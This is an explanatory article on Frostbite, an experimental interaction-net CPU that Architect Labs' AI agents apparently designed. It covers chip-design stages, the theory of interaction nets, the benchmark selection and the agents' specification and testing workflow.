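# Frostbite, the CPU architecture designed by Architect Labs' AI agents

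## What Frostbite is and how a processor is designed

Frostbite is an experimental general-purpose processor (CPU) that the US startup Architect Labs announced on 18 November 2026. AI agents designed it. As Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) recounts, they worked on every layer from the compiler and the instruction set down to the circuits and the final chip layout. Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs that compute by rewriting connected pairs of nodes. On a set of 25 test programs it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core and 8.77 times the performance per unit of area, two ratios that PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) also reports. No factory has made one yet. Frostbite exists as a software model and as a layout for a 7-nanometre process, as Dosi (2026), in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata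 dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt*, points out. ("7-nanometre" is the trade name of a generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer the size of any particular part of the chip.)

Architect Labs is a Palo Alto company of about 18 people. It was founded by Ebrahim Hussain, who had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Aaditya Subedi, who had researched AI code verification at Harvard. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that they met at Stanford and dropped out to start the firm. The company came out of stealth on 18 June 2026 with $24 million of seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026). Contract manufacturers such as TSMC let companies sell chips without owning a factory, and Architect Labs wants to let them get custom chips without employing chip designers. In Manufacturing Business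 Technology's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth*, the company calls this a "designless" industry, open to anyone with a workload. Its earlier chip, Redwood, unveiled in August 2026, started from a specification written by two people, whereas for Frostbite the agents also designed the architecture.

### From a workload to a chip

A layout is the last thing a design team produces before manufacturing begins. Much of the work comes earlier, and each stage can expose mistakes that were not visible in the previous one.

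Design begins with a workload, the programs that the processor has to run well. This stage produces only a list of programs with an input size for each. People picked the 25 test programs for Frostbite, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes. Running the programs on an existing machine can show that they lack a property the designers hoped to exploit, such as enough work that can be done in parallel. It cannot show that the list is unrepresentative of what customers will run, so that mistake can remain uncorrected in the finished chip.

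The next step is to define the instruction set, or ISA, in a manual that lists the operations a processor offers to software and how they are encoded as bits. Errors in the manual tend to surface when somebody writes a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions. An operation may be missing, two passages may conflict, or a common task may take twenty instructions when two would have been enough. Most new processors avoid these problems by adopting an established instruction set such as x86 or Arm. Frostbite has a new one, so existing x86 and Arm programs do not run on it.

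The microarchitecture is the internal organisation of circuits that carries out an instruction set. The same instruction set can have many microarchitectures, which is why an Intel and an AMD chip can run the same copy of Windows. At this stage, designers decide how many arithmetic units there are, how large each memory is and which parts exchange data. They usually test these choices in a software model that counts clock cycles. The model is useful for finding bottlenecks, such as four arithmetic units fed by a memory that delivers one value per cycle. Area and power figures are still estimates, because there are no circuits to measure.

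The register-transfer level (RTL) code is the first outline of the circuits. It describes the chip's registers, which are small stores that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them. Engineers write it in languages such as Verilog. It looks like software, but SiliconANGLE points out that all the pieces of code are active at once, since they stand for circuits that sit side by side on the chip. A simulator can run the RTL on test inputs and show errors such as a wrong sum, a value that arrives one cycle late, or two units stuck forever because each is waiting for the other.

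Engineers find such bugs through verification, which checks the design against its specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats verification as an activity that runs through the whole flow, with failures at any point sending the work back to an earlier stage. Engineers write tests by hand and generate random inputs within legal limits. They also place assertions in the code, which are conditions that must always hold ("this queue never overflows"), and track which situations the tests have reached. Verification produces tests, proofs, coverage figures and a long list of bugs.

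Testing alone cannot fully verify a processor design. A unit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10^22 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every input and every state. But the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A proof that a queue never overflows, for example, does not show that the queue keeps its entries in order, so somebody must also specify that requirement.

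*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle. *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that built a different processor, cites estimates that verification takes over half the total spending. A single tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory, can cost tens of millions of dollars, so designers want to find any bugs beforehand.

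Synthesis turns the RTL into logic gates. A tool translates the code into an abstract graph of simple logic operations, shortens that graph, and maps it onto the standard cells (ready-made gates) that the factory supplies. The result is a netlist, which *AutoEDA* (2025) describes as a list of interconnected gates. Some RTL that simulates correctly fails at this step because it doesn't describe a circuit that can be built. Synthesis also gives the first serious estimates of area and speed. The speed depends on the slowest path between two registers. If a signal needs 1.25 nanoseconds to get through the gates along that path, the clock cannot tick more than 800 million times a second.

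During layout, engineers or their tools arrange the large blocks on a floorplan, place the individual gates, build the network that carries the clock signal, and route the remaining wires through layers of metal. The result is the GDS, the layout file that a chip factory works from. Wires may be too long or too crowded, and shapes may break the factory's rules on spacing and width. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting circuit quality from source code, notes that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times. Faisal (2026), in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*, reports that Frostbite's estimated clock speed fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. Such a drop is usually caused by the real wires, whose effects can only be estimated during synthesis.

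Fabrication comes last and produces chips that engineers package, mount on a circuit board and try to start up. This is their first chance to find manufacturing defects, measure power instead of calculating it, and discover bugs that every earlier check missed. They can do some of this testing sooner on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture so that it behaves like the new design at a lower speed. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students take designs all the way to silicon and use FPGA prototypes to test start-up, the interaction of hardware and software, and physical peripherals. The students learn from the prototypes that subsystems can each pass simulation and still fail to work together as a chip.

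Frostbite has been through every stage except fabrication. Faisal says Architect Labs expects to need several tape-outs to match its figures against real silicon.

### How a conventional core finds parallel work

The case for a new kind of processor rests on what the existing kind spends its circuits on. A core is the part of a processor that runs a program's instructions, and the program reaches it as a list, one instruction after another. Many neighbours on that list have nothing to do with each other and could run at the same time. Take these four, where r1 to r8 are registers:

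1. Load r1 from memory.
2. Add r1 and r5, and put the result in r2.
3. Add r6 and r7, and put the result in r3.
4. Add r3 and r8, and put the result in r4.

Instruction 2 needs the result of instruction 1, and instruction 4 needs the result of instruction 3. The instructions have no other dependencies. Suppose the load takes three clock cycles and each addition takes one. The table shows when each instruction starts on three kinds of core.

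| Cycle | Single-issue, in-order | Dual-issue, in-order | Dual-issue, out-of-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | – | – | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | |
| 6 | 4 | | |

An in-order core starts instructions in the order they are listed. When instruction 2 waits for the load, every later instruction waits too, and the simplest core needs six cycles. A dual-issue core can start two instructions in the same cycle, which saves one cycle here. Any core that can start more than one instruction per cycle is called "superscalar". An out-of-order core starts whichever instructions have their inputs ready, so instructions 3 and 4 run during the wait. It finishes in four cycles, which is the minimum with these timings because the load and the addition that depends on it take four.

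The saving here is one cycle out of five, but it can be larger when a load has to go to main memory. Such a load can take hundreds of cycles, and an out-of-order core can fill part of that time with later instructions.

This requires extra bookkeeping. The core has to hold a large buffer of waiting instructions and continually check which are ready. Programs also reuse a few dozen register names, so unrelated instructions can appear to conflict, and extra circuits rename the registers to remove these false conflicts. Results must take effect in the original order, in case an earlier instruction fails and the core has to discard later work. Dependencies through memory are even harder to track. If one instruction writes to the address in r5 and the next reads from the address in r6, the second depends on the first only when the two addresses are equal, which may not be known until the program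 runs.

Architect Labs objects to this waste. Ordinary languages and compilers hide the dependencies between parts of a program, and the hardware has to rediscover them at run time. Very-long-instruction-word (VLIW) processors were another attempt to avoid this search. Their compilers bundle operations that can safely run together, so the core needs no circuits to find them. But a compiler can rarely tell in advance how long a load will take. Frostbite's interaction nets instead keep the dependencies in the program itself.

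For its headline result, Architect Labs compares Frostbite with what it describes as a modern superscalar CPU. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, calls the same CPU an in-order core. Both descriptions are right, since it is a dual-issue, in-order design like the one in the middle column of the table. But a reader who sees "modern superscalar" will probably picture a laptop's out-of-order core, while TechSpot likens this one to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks. It has little of the machinery just described, so a win over it doesn't measure how much removing that machinery would save.

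### Why shared memory costs area and power

The other way to do more at once is to put several cores on a chip. Clock speeds stopped climbing around the early 2000s. After that, single-core performance kept rising, but much more slowly. Architect Labs writes that the industry moved to multiple cores because single-core performance largely stalled, which slightly overstates the slowdown.

Main memory is far too slow to supply a core directly, so each core keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory close by. Often there are two or three levels of cache, each larger and slower than the last. When two cores cache the same data, their copies can disagree. Suppose the value x is 5 and both cores have it in their caches. The first core changes its copy to 6. If nothing else happens, the second core goes on reading 5, and a program that uses x to pass a message between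 the cores breaks.

A coherence protocol prevents this. In the common kind, a core must obtain sole ownership of a cache line, the block of memory (typically 64 bytes) that contains the value, before writing to it. The protocol sends messages that invalidate every other copy, and the core writes once the other caches have confirmed. When the second core next reads x, its copy is marked invalid, so it fetches the new one. Ownership covers the entire line, so two cores that write to different values in the same line will pass the line back and forth even though they share no data.

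The caches and the records of which cores hold which data take up chip area. A simple directory keeps these records with one bit per core for each cache line. A 64-byte line is 512 bits, so the directory adds 12.5% to the storage with 64 cores and 50% with 256. Real designs compress the directory, which causes some unnecessary messages. Cache lookups and sending messages and data across the chip use power, and the traffic tends to grow with the number of cores that share data. Architect Labs expects to do without much of this hardware because every value in an interaction net has exactly one owner.

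### Performance per watt and performance per area

Performance per watt is the rate at which a processor does work, divided by the power it draws. Performance per area is the same rate divided by the silicon it occupies. Two invented cores will do as an example:

- Core A completes 100 tasks per second with 2 watts and 1 mm²: 50 tasks per second per watt, and 100 per mm².
- Core B completes 60 tasks per second with 0.4 watts and 0.5 mm²: 150 tasks per second per watt, and 120 per mm².

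Performance per watt and performance per area do not measure speed. Core B has three times the performance per watt of core A and 1.2 times the performance per area, but it is 40% slower. A watt is one joule per second, so performance per watt is the amount of work done per joule. Frostbite's ratio of 4.59 therefore means that a typical program from the test set uses about 22% of the energy it would use on the core it is compared with. The area ratio matters most to a buyer who can fill a chip with many copies of a design and keep them all busy.

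Both measures also depend on factors other than the architecture. A circuit's switching power grows with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by a fifth at the same clock rate reduces switching power by 36%. A slower clock usually permits a lower voltage, so a core can look efficient just because it ran at a low clock rate and voltage. A newer manufacturing process shrinks the area and power of almost any design. A fair comparison has to hold the clock rate, voltage and process equal, or correct for the differences.

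Engineers calculate a chip's power use before the chip exists. They typically simulate a program, count how often each wire switches between 0 and 1, multiply by the energy each switch should take, and add an allowance for the current that leaks through idle circuits. TechSpot notes that every power figure for Frostbite comes from models of this general sort rather than from measurements.

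## Interaction nets, the model of computation behind Frostbite

The wires of an interaction net represent the dependencies that a conventional core has to recover at run time. In *Interaction Nets* (1990), the French mathematician Yves Lafont derived the model from linear logic, a system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption.

### Nodes, ports and rules

A net consists of nodes and wires. Each node has a type, which determines how many ports it has. Each port can hold one wire. One port is the principal port, and any others are auxiliary ports. A wire has exactly two ends. Ports without a wire connect the net to the outside, for example to deliver its result.

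Two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their principal ports. All computation happens at active pairs. A rule replaces the two nodes with a small piece of net, attached to the wires that led to their auxiliary ports. Each such replacement is called an interaction. Each pair of node types has at most one rule, so the types of the two nodes determine which rule applies. The program has finished when no active pairs remain.

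Adding small whole numbers takes three types of node:

- Z stands for zero and has only a principal port.
- S stands for "one more than". Its auxiliary port leads to the number that it adds one to, so 2 is S(S(Z)).
- Add has its principal port on the first number. One auxiliary port leads to the second number and the other delivers the sum.

Addition also needs two rules. When Add meets an S, the S moves to the output and Add moves on to the rest of the first number, because (x + 1) + y equals (x + y) + 1. When Add meets Z, both nodes disappear and the second number connects directly to the output, because 0 + y equals y. The table shows each step of 2 + 1 and 1 + 1, where Add(a, b) means an Add node with a on its principal port.

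| After step | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)) | Add(S(Z), S(Z)) |
| 1 | S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))) | S(Add(Z, S(Z))) |
| 2 | S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))) | S(S(Z)) |
| 3 | S(S(S(Z))) | finished |

The first sum takes three interactions and the second takes two. A program that needs both has five interactions to do, but the two nets don't touch, so a machine that can rewrite two pairs at once finishes in three steps. (The number of interactions depends only on the first number. 1 + 2 has the same answer as 2 + 1 and takes one interaction fewer.)

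Two sums can partly overlap even when one needs the result of the other. In (1 + 1) + 1, the outer Add's principal port is connected to the inner Add's output, which is an auxiliary port, so at first only the inner Add can interact. Its first interaction sends an S to the output. The outer Add can start on that S while the inner Add finishes, so the five interactions take four steps. An ordinary program would normally finish the inner sum before starting the outer one.

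Representing the number one million this way would take a million S nodes. Practical systems instead store a whole binary number in one node and do the arithmetic with ordinary circuits.

### Why the order of rewriting does not matter

Two active pairs can never share a node, because each node has only one principal port and a single wire connects that port to one other port. The rules also act locally. *Compiling Process Networks to Interaction Nets* (2016) explains that no rule can copy or erase a distant part of the graph, so one interaction cannot interfere with another.

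Suppose a net contains two active pairs, A and B. Rewriting A leaves B's two nodes joined at their principal ports, so the rule for B still makes the same replacement. Rewriting A and then B therefore gives the same net as rewriting B and then A. This property is called strong confluence.

All complete runs that start from the same net also end in the same net, after the same number of interactions. Take two such runs, and let B be the first pair that run 1 rewrites. Run 2 must also rewrite B at some point, since nothing else can remove it and a run is not complete while an active pair remains. The earlier interactions in run 2 leave B alone, so the rewrite of B can swap places with them one at a time until it comes first. These swaps don't change the final net or the number of interactions. Repeating the procedure for each later interaction of run 1, in order, turns run 2 into run 1.

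Conventional threads offer no such guarantee. If two threads each add one to a shared counter that holds 5, the counter can end at 6 instead of 7, because both may read the 5 before either writes its result. Programmers prevent this with locks, but a forgotten lock may cause a fault only once in a million runs.

Some programs are supposed to depend on timing, such as a server that answers whichever of two requests arrives first. Plain interaction nets can't express these programs because every node type has exactly one principal port, and a node that could respond to either of two neighbours would need two. Alexiev (1998) studied this limit.

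A parallel machine must still coordinate some interactions, because two active pairs can share a wire even though they can't share a node. In the second step of (1 + 1) + 1, for example, both interactions reattach an end of the wire between them, and without coordination the machine could lose the connection. HVM2, a program that runs interaction nets on ordinary computers, avoids this with atomic operations, which are memory updates that no other thread can interrupt. Its developer, Victor Taelin, describes the method in a paper included in the software's documentation, Docs.rs' *hvm 2.0.22*.

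### Copying and discarding values

Because a wire has two ends, every value in a net goes to exactly one place. This property, called linearity, is why Frostbite can do without much of the usual coherence hardware. But ordinary programs often use a value twice, as in x + x, or never, as when a function ignores an input, so the compiler has to add nodes that copy or discard values.

A duplicator's principal port connects to the value being copied, and its two auxiliary ports connect to the copies. When it meets an S, it puts an S on each output and moves on to the rest of the number. When it meets Z, it leaves a Z on each output and disappears. Copying 2 takes three interactions, and adding the copies takes another three. The Add node can start as soon as the first S comes out of the duplicator, so all six interactions take only four steps.

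An eraser removes each S it meets until it reaches Z, and then the eraser and Z both disappear. Discarding a value is therefore part of the computation, and many erasers can work at the same time. HVM2 doesn't need a garbage collector, which languages such as Java and Python use to find memory that a program has stopped using.

Copying and erasing are close to being all that a computer needs. Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that a system with three types of node and six rules is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. The types are a constructor, a duplicator and an eraser, and there is one rule for each of the six possible pairs:

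- Two constructors cancel out and connect their neighbours, and so do two duplicators.
- A constructor and a duplicator pass through each other, which leaves two of each.
- An eraser removes a constructor or a duplicator and becomes two erasers, one for each of its neighbours.
- Two erasers vanish.

Linearity also matters for chip layout, because a value with a single user can sit in a small memory next to that user. Nils Cremer, now at Tendrils Compute, a British startup designing its own interaction-net processor, made this case in a post on nilscrm. Cremer argued that moving data accounts for most of the energy modern chips use, and that a core could keep its values nearby and pass work to its neighbours only when a computation outgrew it. Architect Labs expects the same saving, but its size depends on how often values still have to move, which the theory does not predict.

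### How much parallelism a program contains

Architect Labs illustrates the model with the five-queens puzzle, where the goal is to find ways to place five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. A C++ program tries one position at a time. The same search takes 3,183 interactions as an interaction net. Its critical path, the longest chain of interactions that must happen one after another, is 262 interactions long, so a machine with enough processing units would average about 12 interactions per step.

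As Architect Labs stresses, nobody rewrote the program to get this parallelism. The puzzle does suit the model well, because its search splits into independent branches. A C++ programmer could also run the branches on separate threads, but would have to work out where to divide the search and write the code to do it.

A real machine has a limited number of units. Suppose it has four, the number of tiles in the group that Architect Labs used for its benchmarks. Suppose also that every interaction takes one step and communication takes no time. The machine can then complete at most four interactions per step, so the puzzle's 3,183 interactions need at least 796 steps (3,183 / 4, rounded up).

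The upper limit requires one more assumption, that no unit stays idle while an interaction is ready for it. Every step is then either full, with all four units at work, or short, with fewer than four interactions available. In a short step the machine does everything that is ready, and this makes the longest remaining chain one interaction shorter. There can be at most 262 short steps. The worst case has all 262 of them with a single interaction in each, which leaves 3,183 − 262 = 2,921 interactions for the full steps:

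2,921 / 4 + 262 ≈ 992 steps.

One unit would need 3,183 steps, so four units are between 3.2 and 4.0 times as fast. The same calculation works for larger machines, except that no machine can finish in fewer than 262 steps.

| Units | Fewest steps | Most steps | Speed-up over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 16 | 262 | 444 | 7.2 to 12.1 |
| 64 | 262 | 307 | 10.4 to 12.1 |

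With four units there is nearly always enough to do. Going from 16 to 64 might gain nothing at all.

These speed-ups are relative to one unit of the same kind, not to a conventional core, which might solve the puzzle in fewer operations or perform each one faster. The assumptions are also generous. Some interactions create four nodes and others none, so they are unlikely to take equally long. Wires run between units, so a node may have to wait for a message from the other side of the chip. The machine also has to find the active pairs, distribute them among the units and find room for new nodes. All of this takes time and energy and could push the real speed-up below 3.2.

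Parallelism can grow with the size of the problem. Tendrils Compute ran a program with nested loops over lists of 200 items and counted an average of 274 steps that could happen at once. With lists ten times as long, the same code averaged 2,739. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) reports both figures and adds that Tendrils had published no hardware benchmarks.

If the loops go through every combination of two items, lists ten times as long mean a hundred times as much work. Average parallelism is the work divided by the critical path, and it rose only tenfold, so the critical path must also have become about ten times longer. The larger problem would therefore take about ten times as long even with unlimited hardware. On four units it would take a hundred times as long, because a parallelism of 274 was already far more than they could use.

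### What the model costs

A single interaction can require a lot of memory traffic. HVM2 stores a node with two auxiliary ports in 8 bytes. When a constructor interacts with a duplicator, the software reads two nodes, writes four new ones and sets up four new wires. It therefore reads 16 bytes and writes 48 before connecting anything to the neighbours. By comparison, a conventional core can add two numbers in its registers without accessing memory.

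Two nodes joined by a wire can also lie anywhere in memory, but caches work best when a program reads addresses that are close together. Cremer describes CPU caches as "hopelessly lost" on this kind of access. Small memories beside each processing unit would help if they could hold the part of the graph that the unit is working on.

Copying large data takes a lot of work in an interaction net. A C program can share a list between two functions by giving each of them its 8-byte address. In a net, a duplicator has to go through the whole list, so copying a thousand elements takes at least a thousand interactions. HVM2 can copy numbers and fixed pieces of program code in one step, but not data structures that a program builds as it runs. Cremer therefore expects programmers to keep thinking about parallelism, if only to avoid unnecessary copies.

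Arrays are another weak point. A conventional processor calculates the address of element 700 and reads it directly. A plain net can only follow wires, so it would have to pass 699 other elements in a list, or descend ten levels in a balanced tree of 1,024 elements. Taelin points out that a runtime could offer arrays as a new type of node with its own rules. An array would then be a single value with one owner, and updates to two different elements would have to happen one after the other unless the program first split the array in two.

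Interaction nets offer no parallel speedup on long sequential chains. To compute 1,000 + 1, the Add node has to interact with a thousand S nodes and a Z one at a time. All 1,001 interactions are on the critical path, so a thousand processing units would be no faster than one. *Parallel Evaluation of Interaction Nets* (Mackie and Sato, 2016) tested when parallel evaluation helps. Some of the nets in its case studies were sequential and could not benefit, while others had the potential to run in a highly parallel way. Architect Labs included a group of sequential programs among its 25 tests, and on those Frostbite has to rely on completing each interaction quickly.

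A machine that rewrites every active pair it finds may also do work that nobody needs. If a program builds a large structure and reads only one branch of it, HVM2 builds the whole structure anyway. It can even get stuck on a function that most languages handle easily:

- If x is 0, return 0.
- Otherwise, return 1 plus the function of x − 1.

HVM2 starts on the second line before it knows whether x is 0, so it keeps expanding the function forever. Splitting the function into separately named parts prevents this, because HVM2 expands a named part only when something connects to it. On a chip, unnecessary interactions would waste power.

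### Earlier systems that ran interaction nets

Researchers built software for interaction nets long before anyone designed a chip for them. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (2015) lists several such programs, including INET and amineLight, which were designed for efficiency, and in2, which displayed the nets as pictures. Kahl's *A Simple Parallel Implementation of Interaction Nets in Haskell* (2015) reports promising speed-ups on several cores. The speed-up on four cores was far less than fourfold, however, because the program treated each tiny interaction as a separate parallel task.

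Other researchers came to the same kind of graph from functional programming, the style of Haskell and Lisp, while looking for a way to evaluate functions without repeating work. In *Higher-Order Company*, a history of Taelin's own firm, Taelin describes the Bologna Optimal Higher-order Machine as the first serious attempt to make such a method fast. It used too much memory and too many interactions to beat ordinary Haskell. Taelin's first version of HVM halved the memory for some nodes and reached about 30% of the speed of GHC, the standard Haskell compiler. It overtook GHC in some benchmarks when running on several cores, but its parallel evaluator had serious bugs that Taelin could not fix.

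HVM2 replaced it with a new parallel design. Taelin's paper gives its throughput on an Apple laptop processor and on an Nvidia graphics card (GPU):

| Hardware | Threads | Million interactions per second | Relative to one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Max | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| Apple M3 Max | 16 | 5,200 | 13 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32,768 | 74,000 | 185 |

A thirteenfold gain from 16 threads is very good, and it confirms that software can exploit the parallelism of a net without help from the programmer. But interactions per second don't measure how fast a program gets its answer. On a single thread, HVM2 is about five times slower than GHC, and it can be 100 times slower in programs with loops and mutable arrays. If programs of both kinds also ran thirteen times faster on 16 threads, HVM2 would be about 2.6 times as fast as single-threaded GHC in the first case and about eight times slower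 in the second.

The figure for the graphics card comes from a very regular program, which applies the same operation throughout a tree. Threads on a GPU work in groups that execute the same instruction at once, so when threads in a group need different rules, some must wait. On a sorting program, HVM2 first ran at only 1,300 million interactions per second. It reached 12,000 million, about a sixth of the peak, after Taelin marked the recursive calls that were worth sharing between threads.

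HVM2 also can't correctly copy a function that copies its input, so a language built on it has to detect and reject such cases. Extra bookkeeping nodes would remove this limitation, but Taelin estimates that they would make HVM2 about ten times slower.

Taelin's company released HVM2 with Bend, a Python-like language that runs on graphics cards. Bend received more than 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the company has kept reworking the software beneath it. In April 2026, HigherOrderCO's *HVM4* still carried a warning that it had not launched. Vine, the language of Frostbite's test programs, has a separate runtime for ordinary computers called the Interaction Virtual Machine (InfoQ, 2025).

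Cremer concluded from HVM that interaction nets need their own hardware. An ordinary CPU needs several instructions to imitate each interaction and has only a few cores to run them on, while a GPU handles irregular work poorly. In Cremer's view, a dedicated processor would certainly rewrite nets faster, but it also has to solve actual problems faster than existing processors, which tens of thousands of engineers have improved over decades. Cremer therefore suggested starting with programs that have plenty of irregular parallelism, such as route planning, scheduling, compilers and some physical simulations. A GPU is already close to ideal for regular work, such as applying one formula to a million numbers.

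## How people and AI agents produced the design

People at Architect Labs chose the programs that the new processor should run well, but they did not tell the agents to use interaction nets. TechSpot reports that the agents settled on interaction nets after reading research papers and trying out rough designs. The team eventually deleted the first specification, and the agents went on to test changes on a software model of the whole chip.

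### Choosing the programs

Architect Labs sorted its test programs by how their work is structured. Parallel programs have many independent pieces that can all run at once. Staged programs run in rounds, and each round needs the results of the one before. Sequential programs are long chains of dependent steps. In branching programs, the data determine which step comes next, and recursive programs split a problem into smaller copies of itself.

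Within each group, the company put some programs in a search set, which the agents could use to tune the design, and the rest in a held-out set for the final evaluation. An asterisk marks a program that the company added later.

| Group | Search set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | gemm (matrix multiplication), chacha20 (encryption), spmv (a mostly empty matrix times a vector) | conv2d (image filtering), radixsort (sorting by digits), pca* (finding the main patterns in data) |
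| Staged | fft (splitting a signal into frequencies), binomial (probably option pricing) | lcs (longest sequence shared by two texts), bfs (searching a network level by level), emeans (probably k-means clustering), lu solve* (linear equations), fea* (forces in a structure) |
| Sequential | biquad (audio filter), sha256 (digital fingerprint of a file) | huffman (data compression), kalman* (tracking with noisy sensors) |
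| Branching | json (reading structured text) | randomforest (classification by decision trees), lz4* (decompression) |
| Recursive | mergesort, nqueens (the queens puzzle) | quicksort, kdtree (search among points in space), fib (Fibonacci numbers) |

The held-out set helps detect a design that fits the search set too closely. Suppose every program in the search set needs at most 300 bytes of some small memory. An agent could cut that memory to 300 bytes, which would save area and power and raise the score. A customer's program that needs 400 bytes would then run badly, and only a program outside the search set could reveal this. Frostbite's efficiency ratio was lower on the held-out set (3.83) than on the search set (6.02). Close tuning to the search set would produce this gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

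Some of the held-out programs closely resemble programs in the search set. Quicksort and mergesort both sort a list by dividing it, and programmers often implement image filtering as matrix multiplication. Good results on the held-out set therefore show that the design works well for other small computations of familiar kinds. None of the 25 is a large program such as a web browser, a database or an operating system. The same people picked both sets, so any kind of program they overlooked is missing from both.

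The mix of programs also affects the headline average, which weights each program equally. Thirteen of the 25 are parallel or staged, the groups in which an interaction net should be able to do the most work at once, and only four are sequential. A company whose customers mostly run long chains of dependent steps would have chosen different programs and might have ended up with a different processor.

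The five programs added later are the most practical in the held-out set. The abstract of the announcement describes all 25 workloads as "initially chosen", but Architect Labs' account of the selection shows that it started with 20, held out half of them, and added the other five "later", without giving a date. If the company picked those five before it knew how Frostbite would perform on them, they are a good test of whether the design generalises, but if it tried a dozen and kept the best five, they would make the result look better than it should.

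The agents' versions of FFT, radix sort and LU follow SPLASH-2, an established collection of parallel test programs, but use inputs a 64th of the size. Architect Labs says the full sizes are unsuitable for exploratory work. Small inputs make each test quick, but they can also hide memory problems. Data that once filled 1 megabyte would need only 16 kilobytes, which may fit entirely in the memory closest to the processor.

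### From research papers to a 141-page specification

The agents began by summarising research papers and existing benchmarks. They then wrote Python models of high-level architectural ideas, compared the ideas and narrowed them down to a single concept.

Such a model can be a few lines of Python. That is enough to estimate that four processing units would need between 796 and 992 steps for the five-queens puzzle, and an agent could rerun the estimate for 16 or 64 units in less than a second. But the estimate leaves out the time that units spend sending each other data, so it would unfairly favor a chip with many small units over one with a few large ones. Nothing at this stage would expose the mistake, because every number comes from the same kind of rough model.

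The agents described the chosen concept in a 141-page PDF. It covered the runtime (the software that manages a program while it runs), the main hardware blocks, how programmers would use the chip, the requirements and the experiments so far. Architect Labs regarded it as a starting point and expected the architecture to change.

The first version of the RTL, the code that describes the circuits, showed that many of the document's numbers and estimates were wrong by a wide margin, according to Architect Labs. TechSpot reports that many were physically impossible.

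This kind of error easily arises with memory. Suppose a specification calls for a small memory that four circuits can read at once. In a Python model, this means changing a 1 to a 4. On a chip, each additional simultaneous read needs its own wires running in both directions through every memory cell, so the area grows roughly with the square of the number of reads. A memory that allows four reads at once can take up to sixteen times the area of one that allows a single read, so it won't fit if the designer budgeted for the smaller area.

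After the first RTL, the team deleted the specification instead of correcting its numbers. An old specification is probably more dangerous to agents than to people. An engineer who helped write it remembers that the estimates on page 80 are out of date, but an agent opening the file for the first time doesn't know this and may design a circuit around them.

### Arcmodel, a specification that runs

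Architect Labs also moved away from prose. The team built its own specification language, ASL, and wrote a model of the whole system in it, called Arcmodel. Faisal gives the reason: the company wanted to keep its agents from drifting into ambiguous specifications in natural language. (Arm has a specification language with the same abbreviation, but ASL at Architect Labs is an in-house language.)

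When several agents work from the same ambiguous sentence, they can design circuits that don't work together. Frostbite consists of small, repeated processing units called tiles. A manual might contain the sentence "When a tile's queue is full, new work goes to a neighbour." One agent could design the circuit that sends the work, assuming that a neighbour without room will refuse it. Another could design the circuit that receives the work, assuming that the sender has checked for room. Both agents have followed the manual, but when both queues are full, the work is lost and the program either stops or gives a wrong answer.

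Human engineers run into the same problem, but they can ask the colleague who wrote the sentence. Agents working in parallel often have only the text, and each may pass its own summary to the next.

Every statement in a formal language has a fixed meaning, so a computer can run the specification. If the model contains a rule for full queues, anyone can test it by filling both queues. If the rule doesn't cover that case, the run will stop or lose the work, exposing the gap before anyone designs a circuit.

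A formal specification can still be wrong. For example, it may precisely define a foolish response to both queues being full. The risk is greater when a team uses the same model to define what agents should build, measure whether a change is an improvement, and check the finished circuits. A mistake in the model then affects all three, so their agreement won't reveal it.

Speed is the other reason to have a model. An RTL simulator computes the value of every register in every clock cycle, while a model of the whole system can skip most of that detail. If a test program takes 10 million cycles and the RTL simulator manages 1,000 cycles per second, one run takes almost three hours. Testing 58 changes on ten programs, one run after another, would take 67 days. A model a thousand times faster would finish in 97 minutes.

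### How the agents tested 58 ideas

Groups of agents, which Architect Labs calls swarms, proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on the fast model. Each attempt could have its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, so a failed experiment did not disturb the others. The company considered 58 ideas and kept 37, according to Faisal. The process also produced a feature nobody had requested, which lets idle tiles take work from busy neighbours.

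Richter (2026), in *CPU-Architektur-Entwurf erzielt in Simulationen bis zu 4,59-fache Effizienz*, emphasises that the agents developed the instruction set, the compiler and the hardware together. This matters because an improvement to one layer often looks useless while the others stay the same. For example, a new instruction might do the work of three old ones. If the compiler never uses it, the test programs run exactly as before and the extra circuits only take up area and use power, so the agents would reject the idea. If the same agent also changes the compiler to use the instruction, the benefit shows up in the first test.

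In a conventional company, separate teams often look after the compiler and the circuits, so a change to both has to wait until both teams have time for it. An agent that can edit the whole project avoids the wait, but it can also break more things at once.

Thirty-seven out of 58 is a success rate of 64%, but the rate alone is weak evidence that the ideas were good. If 58 changes made no real difference and a model's estimates were off by a percent or two in either direction, about 29 of the changes would look like improvements. A team that kept every apparent gain would then keep about 29 useless features. Requiring a larger gain, or testing the survivors again on the RTL, would remove most of them.

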